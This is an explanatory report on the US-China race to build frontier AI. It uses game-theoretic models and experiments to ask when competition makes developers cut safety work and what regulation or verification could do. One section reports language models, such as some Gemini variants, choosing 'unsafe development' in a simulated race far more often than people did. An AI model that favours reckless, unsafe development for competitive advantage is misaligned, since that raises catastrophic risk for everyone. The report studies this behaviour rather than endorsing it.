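# Regulating AI developers with the help of AI when rival states compete

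## The race between AI developers and between states

A handful of companies, almost all in the United States or China, train the most capable AI systems. They compete with one another for customers, researchers and chips. Their governments also compete, because each expects AI to bring economic and military power. In both races, the value of being first tempts each competitor to spend less on safety. A government can try to remove that temptation within its own borders, and rival states can try to remove it by agreement. AI systems might help with either, since much of supervision is reading, testing and checking.

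### The competitors

In this report, a developer is any company or state project that trains AI systems at the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced system at a given time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and xAI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the Chinese field as technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and a few startups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are also Chinese startups.

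China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. They are also short of compute, the chips and processing time needed to train and run AI systems. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the models.

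The US government has been open about wanting to win the AI race. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". When calls for a slowdown grew in September 2026, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

### How the two races feed each other

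Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI developers to slow down but argues that competition between states limits how far they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and he calls for pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work and institutions can follow. In a passage quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

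The influence also runs the other way. The US government does not train frontier systems, so its lead consists of what US companies have built. Anthropic makes this point in its scenarios for 2028, where it credits the "tools for AI dominance" to companies in democratic nations. The government therefore has reason to see any rule on its developers as a disadvantage to the country. Without the rule, the developers keep racing each other and push the frontier forward. Chinese developers follow, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the US lead stays short. That becomes another argument against a rule.

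Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, calls the resulting set of arguments the "but China" bundle. Some concern inputs to AI (talent, data, electricity), and others concern outputs (commercial use, the spread of open-weight models). Qian thinks most of the claims about inputs matter little for pacing. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but advanced chips and memory limit its compute, and spare power does not replace them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* challenges the bundle by estimating how far safety rules would set America back. Assuming a tenfold American advantage in compute, it puts the loss from safety advocates' concrete demands at perhaps 1–2% of the race. This is a blogger's estimate, and it does not cover a deliberate slowdown of the whole frontier, which would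 set America back far more.

A developer can cite China without opposing regulation. Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and he also wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Export controls on chips are one means of keeping that lead. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which took the call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. The export controls give a Chinese reader some reason to doubt that call.

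### Three games

Whether anything can stop this depends on what each competitor would do if it knew the other's choice. People who argue about the AI race usually have one of three games in mind, often without saying which.

In this example, two competitors, A and B, can each race or exercise restraint. They may be two companies or two states. Restraint means slowing, pausing or withholding development or release for the sake of safety. The winner of the race gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. A catastrophe takes 50 points from each side, whoever causes it. If neither races, both get 0. A competitor that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. These numbers are invented, and only the probability of catastrophe changes between tables. Each cell gives A's average result, then B's.

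Suppose first that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, whether one side races or both do. A lone racer gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the side that holds back gets −14. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each side with only the expected loss from catastrophe, −5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −14, 4 |
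| **A races** | 4, −14 | −5, −5 |

Racing is better for A whether B holds back (4 rather than 0) or races (−5 rather than −14), and the same holds for B. So both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither competitor gains by switching alone. A competitor that fully believes the other's promise to hold back still does better by racing, so promises are not enough and the payoffs have to change. A penalty on racing of more than 4 points makes mutual restraint stable, and a penalty of more than 9 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. A government can impose such a penalty on two companies under its jurisdiction, but no one has that authority over the United States and China.

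Now raise the probability of catastrophe to 40%, again regardless of how many race.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −26, −14 |
| **A races** | −14, −26 | −20, −20 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. If B restrains, A prefers to restrain (a payoff of 0 rather than −14). If B races, A prefers to race (−20 rather than −26), because the danger exists anyway and A might at least win. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. The remedy is assurance, above all through verification, which lets one party check another's compliance without relying on its word. A needs more assurance when the danger is lower. With these payoffs, A should restrain once it thinks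 B is more than 30% likely to do so. If the probability of catastrophe is 20% instead of 40%, A needs to be more than 80% sure.

The third game appears when it is fairly safe for one side to race but not for both, perhaps because a close rival leaves no time for testing. Researchers try to quantify that effect with formal models of races. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 40% with two.

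| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −14, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −14 | −20, −20 |

This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each would rather yield than collide (−14 rather than −20), but would much prefer that the other yielded. Assurance backfires here, because if A learns for certain that B will restrain itself, A races. Each side also gains from looking unable to stop, so public vows never to slow down are a good tactic unless neither side yields. A large enough penalty would work here too. Without one, the players need a way to settle beforehand who yields, some compensation for the side that does (such as a share in the leader's technology), and a line of communication so that they don't both race expecting the other to yield.

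The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lone racer comes out ahead, which in this scoring happens when the probability of catastrophe is below one in six. More generally, if a competitor counts catastrophe as n times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, which is a problem for the usual argument that fear of a Chinese victory makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does make misplaced trust more harmful, so each side needs more assurance.

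Each player acts on the probabilities it believes. A player who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" ignores the possibility that everybody loses, and will not hold back just because a rival promises to do the same. One such player is enough to make both race: if A believes the first table and B the second, A races whatever B does, and B races because it sees that A will. The tables also include only two players, while Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers, and cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder with each additional player who might defect.

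### How large the American lead is

A competitor with a long enough lead can slow down for a while without any assurance, because its rival cannot overtake it in that time. That is why Amodei's ceiling matters, and why the size of the lead is a policy question. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The current US lead is easier to estimate, though the estimate depends on the measure used.

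The most direct comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. It found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed, so this comparison measures China's lag only indirectly. But the top open models in Epoch's data for those months came from Chinese developers, and the best Chinese model cannot be further behind than the best Chinese open model. Four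 months therefore looks like an upper bound on China's average lag on this index in early 2026.

Other tests show a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. The claim in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap has shrunk to around 3 percent also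 depends on the choice of tests, because two models can score almost alike on an easy test even when one is far more capable. Nor does a gap in scores show how many months one model is behind another.

For safety, open models' lag behind closed ones in dangerous capabilities may matter more than their lag in general ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and a model from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the results cover only cyber skills, that its set-up probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, and that the results can't be used to predict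 when open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Newer evidence seems to support that last caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The tests differ from AISI's, so this does not prove that the gap has widened since July, but it does count against a steady narrowing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months, with pressure from export controls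 and a crackdown on distillation.

All of these figures count from a model's public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months for this, which is one writer's guess. It also reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. By past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead, but IFP thinks Chinese developers regain about six and a half of those months through distillation, which lets them learn from American models. If that is roughly right, distillation removes about half of the lead that American compute would otherwise give. The gap would then depend partly on how fast the American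 developers move, so a six-month pause would not simply cut a seven-month lead to one month.

### AI-assisted governance

The governance of AI includes every law, standard, inspection and treaty directed at AI, whatever tools officials use. AI-assisted governance is narrower and covers only cases where regulators, auditors or treaty partners use AI systems to monitor, evaluate, negotiate or verify. A law that requires developers to report accidents is governance of AI, even if clerks read every report on paper. If the regulator has a language model search those reports for a pattern the clerks missed, that is AI-assisted governance. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which would be AI-assisted governance only if the evaluators used an AI system for some of the checking.

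The tables show where help from AI could matter. A penalty deters in proportion to the chance of being caught, so in the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 20 points stops a developer from racing while the other holds back only if the regulator catches more than one breach in five. In the stag hunt, better checking gives each side the assurance it needs that the other is holding back. In chicken, better checking may do harm, because it lets each side see when the other has yielded. An AI system that inspects a developer is also made by a developer, possibly the same one.

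It is still unclear whether rules and agreements, with or without the help of AI, can end the race. While the race continues, a cautious developer may accept more delay than its rivals in exchange for lower risk. It is also unclear when this reduces the overall risk of a catastrophe caused by any developer, and when it only lets a less careful developer take the lead.

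## How competition leads developers to cut safety work

The three games above take the probability of catastrophe as given, and each competitor either races or holds back. Real developers also decide how much safety work to do, and that decision helps determine how dangerous the race becomes. Formal models of AI races include this choice, and in all of them, putting more resources into safety leaves a developer with fewer for getting ahead. The models differ on what strengthens this tradeoff, and therefore on whether a government should want fewer developers or poorer ones.

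### A race that the winner's caution decides

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a game in which all developers move once, at the same time:

1. Each developer has a capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum. This is how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions.
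2. Each developer picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*.
3. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that things go well. If the winner chose 0.7, the probability of catastrophe is 30%. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
5. A developer gets 1 point if it wins safely and 0 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

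Suppose A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A took every precaution (*s* = 1), B could win with a safety level just under 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to B, while losing to a perfectly safe A is worth only 0.5, so B would cut safety and win. To prevent this, A has to cut safety too. At a safety level of 0.6, A's score is 0.3, and B can beat it only by going below 0.3. Losing is also worth 0.3 to B (half of 0.6), so B no longer gains by overtaking, and A doesn't need to cut safety further. The probability of catastrophe is 40%, even though A is clearly more capable. Both would be better off if A had taken every precaution and B had let it win.

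In general, the highest safety level A can sustain is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. When enmity is below 1, there are also more dangerous equilibria. At an enmity of 1, A's safety level in the example falls to 0.3 and the probability of catastrophe rises to 70%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, A can sustain full safety. Enmity raises the risk because a more hostile runner-up will accept a more dangerous victory, so the leader must cut safety further to keep it from trying to win.

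More developers raise the risk for a different reason. Only the top two affect the risk in this equilibrium, but they are usually closer in capability when there are more developers. If every capability between zero and the maximum is equally likely, the average lead is a third of the range with two developers and a sixth with five. The table gives the resulting probability of catastrophe when everyone knows everyone's capability.

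| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Two developers | Five developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 23% | 45% |

The wider range represents a race in which skill matters more. Full safety still lowers a developer's score by one point, but the gaps between developers are larger, so a leader can more often choose full safety and stay ahead.

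Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the race gets more dangerous as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. When two developers have an enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 4, and no knowledge of either capability, both choose full safety, because cutting it would win too few additional races to be worth the danger. If each knows only its own capability, a weak developer cuts safety to stay in contention, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%. If each also knows the other's, the probability is 23%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety exactly as much as it must to stay ahead. But learning the rival's capability can also reduce the risk. It does so when capabilities are between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, where the risk falls from 56% to 42%, provided the developers settle on the safest equilibrium.

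Both effects also appear in later models of races between states. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes competitors who cut safety when they discover that they are close, and others who give up when they discover that they are far behind. Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, concludes that public information is the less risky kind unless a small lead is enough to decide the race. For transparency rules, this means that the value of publishing capabilities depends on how much a narrow lead is worth.

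### How much depends on winner-takes-all

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, even the smallest lead is enough to win when everyone's capability is known. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a critique by a forum writer, argues that this feature leads developers in the model to cut safety. A developer who is just about to lose can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety, and the small added risk can't outweigh that gain. If a cut only improved the odds of winning, the developer would have to weigh that improvement against the added risk.

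Call a developer's chance of winning *f*, its own chance of a safe result if it wins *s*, and its rival's *r*. Its expected payoff is then *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *e*) × *r*. By differentiating this, the critique finds that shifting resources from safety to speed pays only if

(percentage fall in *s*) ÷ (percentage rise in *f*) < 1 − (1 − *e*) × *r* / *s*.

For example, suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning and an 80% chance of a safe result, with enmity at 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5. If cutting safety work raises one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of a tenth, the cut benefits that developer only if its chance of a safe result falls by less than about a twentieth, to no lower than 76%. If the rival is so careful that the developer would prefer the rival's victory to its own, the right-hand side is negative and the developer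 should move resources into safety. If the rival is reckless, even a developer that doesn't care who wins can have reason to speed up. In one such case, which a reader corrected in the comments, it should do so if its chance of winning is below 25%.

So competition doesn't always lead developers to cut safety work as far as they can. How much they cut depends on how much a small gain in speed improves their odds of winning and how much safety they must give up to get it, and nobody has measured either for real developers. At present, falling slightly behind doesn't appear to put a developer out of the commercial race. Chinese developers months behind the frontier still have customers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another without any of them dropping out. A commenter on the critique suggests that a more realistic game would have hundreds of rounds, each giving developers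 money and power in proportion to their investment in capabilities. Developers would then cut safety to raise next quarter's revenue, even if nobody expected a final victory. People who expect the first very advanced system to give its owner a decisive and permanent advantage believe that being slightly behind at that point would mean losing the race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which three developers choose what share of their compute to put into capability research. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys what all three have at stake. The model covers the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, this period lasts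 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4%.

Developers in Gan's model go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons: each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each wants the prize. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total danger over the period) by 8.3 percentage points. Without the prize, a developer would accept that delay for a reduction of just 0.75 points, so the prize must explain most of the hurry. Its share is less clear when measured by the probability of catastrophe. Removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in that probability between racing and the common rule. Averaging over the two orders in which the motives can be removed attributes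 65% of the gap to the prize, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

The absolute numbers are much less informative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be, but not whether it really is that strong. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed racing behaviour in the model.

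### When the prize is no longer worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how many developers there should be. In their model, developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the probability that it brings catastrophe once it arrives (the "conditional risk").

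In one model, dividing the same total resources among more developers is enough to make the race more dangerous. Each developer puts a larger share of its resources into speed because it has more rivals to beat. Total speed rises, safety work shrinks, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher conditional risk.

Once the number of developers passes what Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda call a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for developers, but they race anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the winner gains 10 points, the loser gets nothing, and everyone loses 50 in a catastrophe. If AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. If more competition raises the risk to 30%, winning is worth −8, and a developer would rather that nobody built AGI. But if it drops out and a rival builds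 AGI, it gets −15. Staying in with an even chance of winning is worth −11.5, so it keeps racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This argument depends on the danger being about the same whether or not one developer quits. If quitting made the other developers slower or more careful, it could be better than staying.

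*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar trap by another method. It treats building AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or postpone, and identifies a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. It concludes that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't necessarily make competitors hold back, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the stag hunt, by contrast, mutual restraint was also an equilibrium. Better safety research may not be enough either. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can.

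Bueno de Mesquita thinks the trap explains why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everyone relieves each developer of the pressure to cut safety work, so a developer can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Such statements fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because a leading developer might also favour rules that weigh more heavily on its smaller rivals.

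Models differ on whether more developers raise the risk. In Gan's model, each additional developer makes the others less willing to slow down, provided the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, individual developers may put less into research, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), additional players reduce recklessness. The players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. The most reckless player determines which activity levels are equilibria, and the danger arises once there are at least two competitors. A year later Polborn co-wrote the model in which more developers raise the risk. The answer depends on how the danger is described. Polborn's 2025 model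 suits a hazard that depends on how far the technology goes, while the newer one suits a hazard that depends on how carefully the winner builds it. AI may involve both, so the case for limiting the number of developers is weaker than the newer paper alone suggests. But the 2025 model also gives a reason not to rely on the good sense of most developers, because the careful ones adopt the same activity level as the most reckless.

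### What the economists' model implies for policy

In this model, a government can change how many developers there are, what resources they have, what they can credibly promise, and whether a public project takes part. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that each of these changes can improve welfare "in some environments".

More resources per developer always bring AGI sooner. In markets below the critical size, they also reduce the conditional risk, while in larger markets they increase it. One explanation for the reduction is that a developer that expects to gain from AGI is impatient. More resources bring AGI closer whatever the developer does, so it can put a larger share of its budget into safety. So a limit on compute would delay AGI in every market, but where only a few developers compete, it could also make AGI more dangerous when it comes. Dziuda therefore recommends limiting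 the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have "room to pursue both safety and new capability".

Consolidation works more directly, because when there are fewer developers, they put a smaller share of a given pool of resources into speed. But it sacrifices some of the benefits of competition, which Dziuda concedes is often good for consumers and innovation. A government can also consolidate only the developers in its own jurisdiction. If the United States merged its five leading developers into two, each would still face dozens of Chinese competitors. The critical market size presumably depends on all the developers with a realistic chance of winning, so how much the merger would help depends on how many Chinese developers have such a chance. With the American lead at several months, perhaps few do.

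A developer can try to slow the race on its own by making a credible commitment. According to UChicago Harris, if one developer convincingly commits to more safety work and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the model, a rival slows down because it has less to fear from a slower competitor and has room for more safety work itself. In the game of chicken, by contrast, one side's restraint encouraged the other to race. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, and that under other prize structures they may not respond with restraint of their own. The commitment must be convincing because rivals have no reason to slow down for a promise that the developer can drop when one of them releases a better model.

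The last proposal is a public project that puts safety before speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more cautious. But it would also add a competitor, which is in tension with the finding that more competitors raise the risk. The project helps only if it stays cautious, and that would be hard for a government that started it to beat China. If the project began to race, it would increase the risk.

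*Strategic Preemption* adds two ways to change developers' payoffs. Well-designed liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive for the firm responsible, and sharing the prize makes being first less important. Prize-sharing is one of the few remedies whose logic holds in both Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and Gan's contest model. It would also require the likely winner to give up part of its winnings in advance.

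### People playing the race

All these results assume that competitors calculate well and care only about payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played the head of a company in a race against one other participant.

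In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe step moved a player forward by 1.0, an unsafe step by 1.5. An unsafe step also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe step. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of this setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

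The table shows the incentives in a race of nine rounds, the average length. It gives the points a player can expect to earn under three patterns of play.

| Pattern of play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe step against a rival who always chooses safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

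At the two higher risk levels, the result is ruinous if both players are reckless. But a player needs only one unsafe step to beat a safe rival, and even at the highest risk level that step adds only a 10% chance of a setback. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, a small cut in safety can change who wins.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe in 64.0% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, perhaps because the reward for a single unsafe step hardly changed. People who chose riskier gambles in a test before the race were also no more likely to choose unsafe. The higher rate at 10% is hard to interpret because the researchers added that treatment later and drew 69%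 of its players from South Africa, compared with 23% at 60%. In regressions that control for nationality, the difference between the treatments is not statistically significant.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. This pattern held across several versions of the analysis, and it resembles the tit-for-tat that people often play in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

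The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first move. It also disappears among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent. In the simpler regressions, which average over all these situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose unsafe than players who were ahead. Falling behind may tempt a careful player to take risks, but the experiment doesn't establish that it drives unsafe development in general.

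The game also differs from the race between AI developers in that the setback hits only the winner who took the risks, so a reckless rival is no danger to anyone else. In the formal models a catastrophe hits everyone, and that shared danger could make restraint worthwhile even for a developer that is losing. Because every participant faced a rival, measuring how much of the unsafe play was due to competition would require a comparison with people developing alone. The players were also anonymous strangers who could not talk, bargain or sign anything, whereas heads of AI companies can do all three and have far more than a few pounds at stake. The finding most likely to carry over is the response to a rival's last move, since developers watch each other's releases closely. If it does, a developer that visibly skips safety tests makes its rivals more likely to skip them too.

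### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models, with copies of a model playing each other. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with those of 340 people from the experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

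The models differed from people more in their sequences of moves than in their averages. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences by similarity, they found eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. GPT-5-nano put 95% of its games into three mostly safe patterns, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two, both of which began with a safe move from each side. Opus 5 chose unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is a sensible response to the odds but differs from how people played. The best predictor of the next choice was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

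The models may not always have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. Larger models may well do better. The models in the main comparison were also sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers changed a single line of instruction from describing a very cautious executive to describing a very bold one, the share of unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference to their choices. A regulator that used language models to forecast how developers would respond to a new rule could therefore get almost any answer by changing the model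 or the description of the executives.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, which bear on the economists' dispute about the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals rose. But the payoffs per round also changed with the size of the group, so these races cannot isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

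## When one developer's restraint lowers or raises the overall risk

A developer that slows down usually makes its own systems less dangerous, but it also gives its rivals a better chance of getting there first. The overall risk combines both effects. In its simplest form it is a sum over all developers:

overall risk = sum of (chance of being first × risk of catastrophe if first)

Suppose that A, a cautious developer, has a 60% chance of building the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 5% risk of causing one if it does. Its only rival, B, has a 40% chance of being first and a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is 11%, with 3 percentage points from A and 8 from B.

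Now A spends more time on testing. This cuts its risk to 3%, but the delay cuts its chance of being first to 40%.

| | Chance A is first | Risk if A is first | Chance B is first | Risk if B is first | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither holds back | 60% | 5% | 40% | 20% | 11.0% |
| A holds back, B carries on | 40% | 3% | 60% | 20% | 13.2% |
| A holds back, B becomes safer | 40% | 3% | 60% | 15% | 10.2% |
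| A becomes safer without losing ground | 60% | 3% | 40% | 20% | 9.8% |

If B carries on as before, A's restraint raises the overall risk from 11% to 13.2%. It lowers the overall risk only if B's risk drops from 20% to less than about 16.3%.

If B doesn't react, A can give up about 7 points of its chance of being first before its extra testing raises the overall risk. If B's risk had been below 9% from the start, A's restraint in the table would have lowered the overall risk even without a reaction from B. If B holds back instead, the overall risk falls as long as A doesn't become careless, because B becomes safer and A, the safer developer, becomes more likely to be first.

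The calculation assumes that only the first developer can cause the catastrophe. If instead both developers finish their systems whoever is first, and each system can fail independently, the overall risk is 24% before A's extra testing and 22.4% after it, so restraint helps even though A loses ground. Anyone who fears that a cautious developer will lose its lead is therefore assuming that the owner of the first system could use it to stop later ones or to protect everyone from them. For races in which the losers can also cause a disaster, *Information in risky technology races*, a forum post about several formal models, recommends giving the most capable developers more incentive to be safe, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

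### How rivals respond

A's rivals may slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect this if the commitment is convincing, and participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to answer a safe move with a safe move. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, conversely, a competitor that races makes its opponents more likely to race. In the example, if B responds by cutting its risk to 15% and slowing down enough for A to keep a 50% chance of being first, the overall risk is 9%.

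B must first notice A's restraint, and a joint pause requires more than that. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's requirements for a meaningful pause include that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop under the same conditions and each check that the others have stopped. Lawfare adds that such a pause might violate antitrust law, so American developers could face legal trouble for pausing together, though none of them wants to pause alone.

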